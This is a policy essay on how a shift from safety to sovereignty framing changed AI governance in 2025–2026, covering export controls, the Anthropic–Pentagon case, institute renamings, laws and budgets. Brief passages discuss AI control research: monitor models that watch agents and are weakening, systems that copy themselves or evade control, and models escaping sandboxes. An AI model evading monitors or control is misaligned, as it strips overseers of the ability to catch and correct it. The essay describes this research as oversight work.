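A risk can become less prominent in at least three ways. Work on another risk may replace work on it (crowding out), the same work may continue under a new name (relabelling), or the agenda may expand to include more risks alongside it (adding).

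Suppose a ministry has 40 officials working on AI, 20 of them on safety. Crowding out would mean moving 10 of the safety officials to a data centre programme, which cuts safety's share of the staff from 50 to 25 percent. Adding would mean hiring 40 new people for the data centres instead. Safety's share would also fall to 25 percent, but all 20 safety officials would still work on safety. Relabelling would mean renaming the safety team "AI resilience", so that nobody has "safety" in their job title, while the team carries on with the same tests.

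| What happened | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Crowding out | Staff, money or meeting time moves from the old risk to the new one, and less work is done on the old risk |
| Relabelling | The same people test for the same dangers under a new name |
| Adding | Total staff, money or meeting time grows, and work on the old risk does not shrink |

An observer cannot tell from percentages and word counts whether work on a risk has been cut or has continued under a new name. That requires absolute figures for staff and spending, and a list of the risks each programme covers. Both can happen in the same organisation. Britain's renamed institute, for example, kept loss of control among its concerns but dropped bias.

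The Trusted AI Commons looks like relabelling, because the tools for testing AI stayed much the same when "safety" was dropped from the name. Relabelling doesn't explain the changes in the summit declarations as a whole, because the New Delhi text leaves out the word "risk" and doesn't describe loss of control in other words either. Nor were new concerns simply added to the old ones, since the later declaration is shorter and the earlier warnings are gone.

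Crowding out fits better, but it requires evidence that the new subjects displaced risk. The New Delhi declaration is short, so its drafters had room for another paragraph. If they left out risk because a government would have refused to sign, a threatened veto kept it out rather than a lack of space.

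## Which AI risks gain attention under a sovereignty frame, and which lose it?

A sovereignty frame should draw attention to a risk that comes from abroad, harms the state itself and has a remedy that a national government can buy or order. A risk should lose attention if it starts at home or if preventing it would mostly benefit people in other countries. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit these predictions, but that doesn't prove that the frame was the cause. Governments had other motives, and the predictions were made after much of the outcome was known.

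Two sets of export controls and a lawsuit, all outside the summits, provide the clearest evidence from 2026. Washington defended its measures on grounds of national security rather than sovereignty, but officials still wanted to protect the state.

### Being cut off from foreign AI

Losing access to a foreign model, chip or cloud service fits a sovereignty frame better than any other risk. The US order of June 2026 cut off users of Anthropic's newest models for about two weeks, and in November the US government turned to chips.

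The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use these chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It said the rule was meant to stop customers from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

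According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

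The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt, so a Malaysian company may need Washington's permission to own the best chips even if a qualifying American company building nearby does not. Nine months earlier in New Delhi, the US delegation had offered other countries AI infrastructure of their own. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) had already described a "dual-track approach" in March, in which Washington promoted complete American AI packages while tightening access to chips.

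American policy has also been hard to predict. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the Biden administration's diffusion framework four months after it was issued. In January 2026, officials began reviewing certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May they reminded exporters that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences too, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to 2023. A government planning a data centre could find this uncertainty as troublesome as any single restriction.

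China is becoming a restrictive supplier as well. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign hospital could keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a supplier might need a licence to install a restricted model on the hospital's own machines. Beijing therefore wants to control the arrangement that would give the hospital more independence.

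The draft is milder than this example may suggest. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and later open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry presents the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

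The risk of being cut off by a supplier country has clearly gained attention, but governments are no safer from it. When a supplier tries to protect its own position, its customers have more reason to worry about losing access.

### Who controls the model?

A government that depends on a foreign model may also fear that someone abroad can secretly change how the model behaves. Taiwan built TAIDE partly because it was concerned about the political values in Chinese chatbots. But the most important legal dispute of 2026 about influence over a model involved an American company that had stated its restrictions openly.

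Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27, 2026, by ordering officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department then cancelled Anthropic's contracts, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which the company considered contradictory.

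Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In the *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), she noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it, and was still discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos. She found this inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

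The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Congress passed the law in 2018 to address the risk that someone might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation in this sense requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the word to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. The question was therefore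 "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant subversion by deception, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now treat ordinary licence terms as a security threat. Thayer (2026) makes the opposing argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that the military faces uncertainty when a company it relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Both concerns are reasonable, because an officer has to know whether the software will work during an operation, and a company may want to know that the government will not blacklist it for declining certain work.

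The ruling applies a familiar sovereignty worry to domestic companies. The Pentagon did not want to depend on an American company's permission, just as other governments do not want to depend on a foreign company's. But the majority did not find that Anthropic had tampered with Claude, so the case is weak evidence that secret influence is common. The case is also unfinished, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

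### Local languages and a few large firms

As expected under a sovereignty frame, the risk that models work badly in some languages has gained attention, most clearly in the New Delhi promise on multilingual testing. Open Future, which was otherwise critical of the companies' promises, accepted that this one addressed a concrete problem. The companies offered to help develop data sets, tests and expertise, which is useful but does not oblige them to fix a model that performs badly.

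A safety frame can lead to the same demand. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Its concern is users' safety, while a government thinking about sovereignty may care more about whether the national language survives. A model that works well in the official language could therefore satisfy a ministry and still fail speakers of small languages.

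It is less clear that a sovereignty frame draws attention to dependence on a few firms. Governments in Paris listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. The New Delhi declaration, Open Future observes, used the word "power" only as part of "empowerment". Participants did raise the subject outside the declaration. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, complained that a small number of American companies held too much power over AI, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because Mistral competes with them.

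A sovereignty frame directs attention to powerful foreign firms. If a domestic firm replaces them, the country may be just as dependent on one supplier. Around the New Delhi summit, the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced plans to invest about $110 billion, partly in "sovereign" AI infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged about $100 billion for data centres. These investments would reduce India's reliance on foreign data centres but would give two companies control over a great deal of national capacity, and both would probably still need foreign chips.

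Alanoca and Okolo worry about a different kind of concentration, in which a single company designs the model, runs the platform, sets the price and writes the safeguards. Replacing a foreign company with a domestic one does not solve this. A government would do more by requiring the company to let customers move their data and inspect the system.

Unequal access received more attention than either subject, mainly because of the growth and access agenda described earlier. Sovereignty can even limit access, as the new licensing requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries shows.

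### Misuse

Misuse is a mixed case because it can threaten states as well as individuals. A sovereignty frame would probably keep officials interested in hackers who might use AI to attack the power grid, but make them less interested in someone who uses it to defraud a pensioner.

China's draft controls fit this pattern. The commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. It described this as a danger to critical infrastructure and national security. AsiaOne reports that Beijing had been worried about the abilities of models such as Mythos.

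The draft would do little, however, about a foreign criminal who asks a Chinese chatbot for malicious code, because access over the internet is exempt. The exemption makes some sense, since a company can monitor an online service for abuse and block users, but can't do this once someone has a copy of the model. But other parts of the draft mainly protect the Chinese state. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

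In the United States, the November rule tightened chip controls but removed the diffusion framework's export-control category for model weights, a model's learned numbers. The government had never enforced that category. Chips matter most to a rival state that wants to train and run powerful models at scale, whereas a small group that wants to misuse an existing model has more use for its weights, because with a copy it can try to remove the developer's safeguards. The government extended the control better suited to competition with China.

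The June order showed that American officials were still interested in misuse and could act quickly when they saw it as a threat to the country.

It is harder to say whether misuse that harms a country's politics from within gains or loses attention. Segun and colleagues report that AI-altered audio and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. In Ghana, a self-described youth organization used ChatGPT to write comments about the presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. A foreign company protected a national election, which may be welcome, but it also decided which political activity to stop. A country with its own model would avoid that dependence, but it would need someone at home whom voters trusted to make those decisions.

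### Loss of control and accidents that cross borders

Loss of control has few of the features that draw attention to a risk under a sovereignty frame. There may be no foreign enemy to blame, a national data centre does not prevent it, and research into it benefits other countries as much as the one that pays for it. Governments did not mention loss of control in their Paris and New Delhi declarations.

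The United States and China nevertheless took up severe AI risks outside the summit. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The dialogue and channel set no common limit on dangerous systems, and neither government had to slow AI development. But the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power were at least discussing severe risks, so the omission of those risks from a summit text is poor evidence that leaders had forgotten them.

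Concern about unpredictable AI can also persist under a sovereignty frame but lead to a different remedy. At a May 2026 hearing on the Anthropic case, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety researchers have long worried about unpredictable models, and would normally respond with more testing or tighter limits on use. Here the government dropped the vendor instead, which does not help much if the replacement is unpredictable too.

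Divided responsibility is likely to weaken the response to accidents that cross borders. If a faulty update to one model caused hospitals in twenty countries to misread the same kind of scan, a ministry concerned with sovereignty might have a backup system ready to protect its own patients. It would have less reason to warn the other nineteen countries, and even less to investigate a national model when only foreigners had reported faults in it.

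Governments show little sign of having filled this gap. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that the New Delhi declaration contained no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards or shared research, though it adds that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. The American and Chinese export controls mainly restrict who gets sensitive technology, so they do little to stop a company from exporting an unreliable chatbot.

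In much of the world, the sovereignty frame had little safety work to displace. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. None had a dedicated AI safety institute.

### An invented example with ten states

An example with invented numbers shows why states may neglect shared risks even if they understand them. Ten equal states each have one unit of money to spend. A unit spent on shared safety prevents 3 units of loss, spread evenly, so each state gains 0.3. A unit spent on domestic computing returns 1.2 to the state that spends it and nothing to the others.

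A state that counts only its own gains will buy computing whatever the other nine do, because it gains 1.2 from computing and only 0.3 from safety. If it counts everyone's gains, it will choose safety, because the total gain is 3 from safety and 1.2 from computing.

| What the states do | Gain to each state | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten buy computing | 1.2 | 12 |
| All ten pay for safety | 3 | 30 |
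| Nine pay for safety and one buys computing | 2.7 for each of the nine, 3.9 for the other | 28.2 |

All ten states would be better off if they all paid for safety, but each would be better off still if only the others paid. Entirely selfish states would therefore have good reason to sign an agreement, provided they could check whether the others were keeping it.

A state may choose only safety even if it cares less about foreigners than about its own people. Suppose it gives a gain abroad a fraction *w* of the weight it gives a gain at home. A unit of safety is then worth 0.3 + 2.7*w* to the state, which exceeds the 1.2 it gets from a unit of computing once *w* is more than one third. If a change of frame lowers *w* from one half to one quarter, the state switches from safety to computing even though the danger has not changed.

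If one state bears half of any loss, it gains 1.5 from a unit of safety, so it pays for safety on its own even if it counts only its own gains. The other nine gain about 0.17 each without contributing and keep buying computing. The total gain is 13.8, slightly more than when every state buys computing but less than half of what full cooperation would bring. A sovereignty frame can therefore support work on a shared risk in a country that would bear a large enough share of the loss.

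The example leaves out a great deal. Real states can spend on both safety and computing, bargain over many years and punish those who break agreements. The tenth unit spent on safety would probably prevent less harm than the first, and nobody knows the size of the losses well enough to quantify them. Domestic computing can help others if researchers use it to test models, or endanger them if it speeds up a race. Computing also returns less than 1.2 if a foreign supplier stops delivering chips. Above all, the example treats each state as a single person, when the officials who choose the spending may not suffer the loss.

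### What states do to their own residents

A sovereignty frame gives the state more authority over AI, so residents benefit only if the state uses that authority for them. It barely covers the risks that the state itself poses.

Facial recognition in Africa illustrates how a sovereignty frame might draw attention to foreign access to data and away from a government's surveillance of its own people. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Zimbabwe feared the government would use cameras in the city of Bulawayo for surveillance. In Uganda, activists objected to police use of facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei, which the police said had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A Ugandan official concerned with sovereignty might ask whether anyone in China can see the footage. A protester has at least as much reason to worry about what the Ugandan police will do with it,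 and using Ugandan-made cameras would not reduce that risk.

DFRLab found nothing concrete in the New Delhi declaration about the misuse of surveillance or systemic bias, and Amnesty International made a similar complaint. But rights already had a minor place at Bletchley, so the sovereignty frame did not push them to the margins, though it may have kept them there.

The dispute over Claude drew the attention of senior officials and judges to domestic surveillance, but only because Anthropic had restricted the use of its model for that purpose. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance, since the department may have objected on principle to a supplier limiting lawful uses. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the department's need to secure AI during a military conflict. The Americans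 whom the restriction was meant to protect were not parties to the case, although the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A programme for AI sovereignty can also protect human rights. Segun and colleagues argue that Africa's history gives it every reason to care about technological sovereignty, and the first point of their action plan is to protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms.

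### Workers and the environment

A government that wants national computing capacity has a reason to play down the problems that data centres cause at home. Energy can still get attention because data centres need electricity, but officials may treat it as a supply problem and give less attention to emissions or water.

The Paris summit is a partial exception because of its research projects on energy and jobs. Its participants described it as the first of the summits to discuss AI and energy. In New Delhi, governments encouraged energy-efficient infrastructure, but DFRLab criticized the summit for avoiding discussion of the environmental effects of large models and for including too few worker organizations. India's technology minister projected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The desire for growth may explain much of this neglect, with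 or without a sovereignty frame.

### Military AI was missing under both frames

Some gaps predate the change of frame. A footnote to the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments had therefore already excluded military AI when safety was their main subject, even though a weapon that selects its own targets can malfunction or escape human control like any other AI system.

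Military AI was most likely excluded because armed forces did not want a summit to discuss limits on their weapons, and because a wider agenda would have made agreement harder. The drawback, under either frame, is that governments can discuss a hospital chatbot at length without discussing a military system built on the same model.

Military AI received attention elsewhere in 2026, mostly as something the state needs to have and control. The Pentagon wanted a model without a supplier's restrictions, and Beijing proposed to keep the technology of its defence agents in China. The US-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons is the main exception, because it limits what the two governments themselves may do with AI.

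### The record by risk

The last column of the table refers only to attention. A risk can gain attention and still grow, as the danger of being cut off did in 2026.

| Risk | What a sovereignty frame predicts | Record of 2025 and 2026 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being cut off from foreign models, chips or cloud | Strong gain, since the cause is foreign and the state suffers | US order in June, US chip rule in November, Chinese draft controls in October | More |
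| Hidden foreign influence over a model | Gain | Taiwan built its own model; the main US case concerned a domestic company's open restrictions | More, with little proof of hidden influence |
| Neglect of local languages | Gain, especially for national languages | Thirteen companies promised better testing in New Delhi | More |
| Dependence on a few firms | Gain if the firms are foreign | A priority in Paris, not addressed directly in New Delhi; large domestic firms expanded in India | Mixed |
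| Unequal access | Gain for a state's own access | Central in New Delhi, while five more countries came under US chip licensing | More, mainly because of the access agenda |
| Misuse | Gain where it threatens the state | China named malicious software; Washington acted in June but dropped its category for model weights | Mixed |
| Loss of control | Loss, since the benefits of prevention are shared | Absent from the Paris and New Delhi declarations; US-Chinese dialogue began in September 2026 | Less at summits, some elsewhere |
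| Accidents that cross borders | Loss, apart from national backups | No enforceable standards in New Delhi; a US-Chinese incident channel | Less |
| Harms a state does to its own residents | Loss, since the state is the one to protect | No concrete measures on surveillance in New Delhi; a company's contract raised the issue in Washington | Little under either frame |
| Costs to workers and the environment | Loss, except for energy supply | Research projects in Paris, few commitments in New Delhi | Mixed, then less |
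| Military AI | Attention to capability more than to limits | Paris footnote excluded it, as at earlier summits | Missing from summits under both frames |

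## Did institutions, laws and money follow the words?

Governments changed their AI policies much less than their summit declarations. Britain kept studying loss of control under a new name, and new legal duties for developers of frontier AI took effect in the EU and California after the dangers of frontier AI had disappeared from the declarations. Actions matched the change in language more closely in the United States, where the government narrowed its testing centre's mission in 2025 and the centre had stopped publishing its research by late 2026.

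### Britain's institute

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

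Outsiders disagreed about what the new name meant. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw it as a turn towards defence and national security. An OECD analyst's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the new mandate as broader because it covers both safety and security.

On loss of control, later work supports the OECD's reading. The AI Security Institute lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that don't) and autonomy among its research areas. In its work on autonomy, it studies whether a system can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. After the renaming, the UK government announced a £5 million grant programme that covers protecting critical systems from failure as well as preventing misuse. This partly answers the Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would neglect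 malfunctions.

In December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether people can still catch an AI agent when it does something undesirable. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. The report tracked the properties that such monitoring depends on, using the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. It found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. It also mentions a recent incident during the institute's testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended.

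An institute interested only in criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to do this research. But one report does not show how staff are divided between loss of control and misuse, so that balance may still have changed.

The institute reported just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now has more than 100, with funding of £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60 percent.

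The institute also moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce there is supposed to use AI to promote growth and improve public services. Raconteur reports that the Cabinet Office also shares responsibility for the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies. The Cabinet Office now oversees both the testing of frontier models and some investment in AI.

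This could put pressure on the testers, but it also brings them closer to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham on November 29. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

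Work on bias has fared worse. Kyle told Parliament in 2025 that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government broke up that department in July 2026, and its fact sheet on the reorganization does not mention bias.

Britain has named loss of control as a risk and funded research on it, but has not made rules about it. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister began her reply by describing its research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not yet done so.

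### The American centre

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to CIO Dive, he complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security".

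Even so, much of the new mission was about national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

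The word "demonstrable" favours risks that have already caused visible harm, such as hacking, over loss of control. A few months earlier, the Center for AI Policy had advised the United States to keep both misuse and technical faults in its institute's remit, whatever the institute was called.

Carvao (2025) argued that the institute's new name marked a real shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the contrary view that the institute's core mission would continue.

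Later events were closer to Carvao's expectation. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By autumn the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same investigation, adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff might find it harder to publish an unwelcome test result if they answer to people who promote American AI abroad, though no such case has come to light.

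A centre may test models without publishing anything. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test that should help government agencies judge how much risk a model poses in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Chemical weapons were one of the "demonstrable risks" in the 2025 mission.

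The budget did not fall when the name changed, mainly because it was already tiny. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the original institute in fiscal 2024 and, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), up to $10 million for its successor in fiscal 2026. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Congress would still have to provide the money, since an authorization only sets a limit.

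### The international network

Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a method, testing, but not its purpose. Members can still compare methods, and the network had no power to regulate companies before the change.

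Other governments kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names. Canada launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024. India announced one in January 2025, about a year before it hosted the summit whose declaration left out the word.

### Laws in Europe

The clearest retreat was in Europe. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm. On February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so that October.

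The Commission announced the withdrawal in its annual work programme, which takes months to prepare, so the date is weak evidence of a link with the summit. Victims still have another route through a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It helps someone injured by a faulty medical system, but does little for someone rejected by a hiring system because of her ethnicity.

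In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under these rules, providers face extensive duties, including documentation and monitoring (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). CEPA describes simpler rules as one part of a European growth strategy that also includes public funding for computing and a push for companies and public services to use AI.

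The EU moved in the other direction on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice on how to comply lists loss of control among these risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. The AI Act set August 2, 2026, as the date when the Commission could start fining companies that break the rules.

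The Paris statement had left out loss of control six months before these duties began. The code's drafters were already at work, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described "promising advances" in their first drafts. However, the duties are weak evidence of European priorities after the summits changed, because the EU had passed the AI Act in 2024. They may be a delayed product of the earlier agenda.

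### Laws in the United States

California is better evidence, because its governor signed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, well after the change at the summits. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes serious harm from a model that evades its developer's control. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

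The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Faveri and colleagues found no federal laws or regulations that applied to AI systems such as language models and agents as of October 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and told agencies to undo what they had done under it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outside researchers therefore cannot check what companies have agreed to test.

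Some members of Congress want binding rules. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for mandatory safety standards and independent testing. They were concerned about cyberattacks and about models escaping a sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Roll Call reports that a bipartisan draft Obernolte is preparing with the Democrat Lori Trahan includes frontier safety provisions but would also override many state AI laws. Whether the draft would strengthen or weaken the rules depends on how its provisions compare with California's.

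### Which risks do the rules cover?

Faveri and colleagues found that most US state AI bills in 2025 dealt with the public sector's own use of AI, although frontier AI laws get much of the attention. Legislators set up task forces, required lists of the AI systems that agencies use or added conditions to government purchases. Colorado went further and required private developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, although a task force was soon revising the law. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

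| Risk | Binding rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | EU duties on the most powerful models; California and New York laws | US federal measures are voluntary, and Britain has no law on frontier AI |
| Accidents and unreliable systems | EU law on defective products; EU duties on high-risk uses | The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties |
| Discrimination | Colorado law; audits in New York City; EU duties on high-risk uses | The EU dropped its liability proposal, and Britain's institute dropped the subject |
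| Effects of data centres on local people | None of these laws | Congress has considered better measurement |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | None of these laws | Governments mostly respond with investment |

Dependence on suppliers fits a sovereignty frame better than any other risk, yet it has the fewest rules here. A government cannot simply order a foreign company to keep a service running, and may find it more practical to buy an alternative. Counting laws therefore makes dependence look more neglected than it is.

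The June 2026 committee meeting in Washington also shows how a risk can stay out of a law without a vote. One of the bills would direct NIST to improve how it measures the energy and water that data centres use. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, had planned an amendment on how this use affects surrounding communities. She told the committee that she didn't offer it because the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did. The chairman replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume a proposal would automatically be considered. If her account is right, this is close to what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, and we know about it only because she complained in public.

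### Money for computing and money for testing

Governments plan to spend far more on domestic computing, models and companies than on safety testing. The table lists only public money, but the sums cover different periods and purposes, so they are unsuitable for ranking countries.

| | Domestic computing, models and companies | Safety testing and research |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion over four years for its AI plan; £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, with £60 million more pledged; £1.1 billion hardware plan | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute, with £120 million more pledged |
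| EU | €58 billion announced for two programmes, InvestAI and AI Factories | About €9 million offered to outside experts for assessing severe risks, in addition to the cost of the EU's own staff |
| India | ₹4,563 crore (about $550 million) over five years for computing | ₹20 crore (about $2.5 million) over the same period for "safe and trusted AI" |
| United States | $5 billion pledged for AI in scientific research | Up to $10 million for the testing centre in fiscal 2026 |

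The figures for computing and companies are mostly plans and pledges, and none of them measures actual government spending. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion in Britain's 2025 spending review will pay for university courses, AI in public services and a twentyfold expansion of public computing for research. A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the hardware plan includes up to £400 million for buying new types of chips. Some of these British programmes may overlap, so adding them up could count the same money twice.

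The American pledge is for using AI in science, so it is only loosely a sovereignty programme. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, so some of the added money for AI may come from other research. Export controls are another way to protect the state, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau that enforces them. That is about 40 times what the testing centre could receive in 2026, though the bureau also controls many technologies other than AI.

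Private investment is much larger than public spending and easy to mistake for it. RUSI lists the $500 billion Stargate project, a €150 billion initiative by European companies and a $112 billion commitment by France as parts of one investment race, but all three consist mainly of private money. The British government has pledged £100 million for a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits cost the companies less than the same amount in cash, and the companies set the price of the service the credits buy.

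Spread evenly, Britain's £2 billion would come to £500 million a year, about seven and a half times the institute's regular budget. India plans to spend more than 200 times as much on computing as on safe and trusted AI. These ratios are a poor measure of neglect because chips and buildings are expensive, while a good testing team consists mostly of people. The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so some computing spending also supports safety testing.

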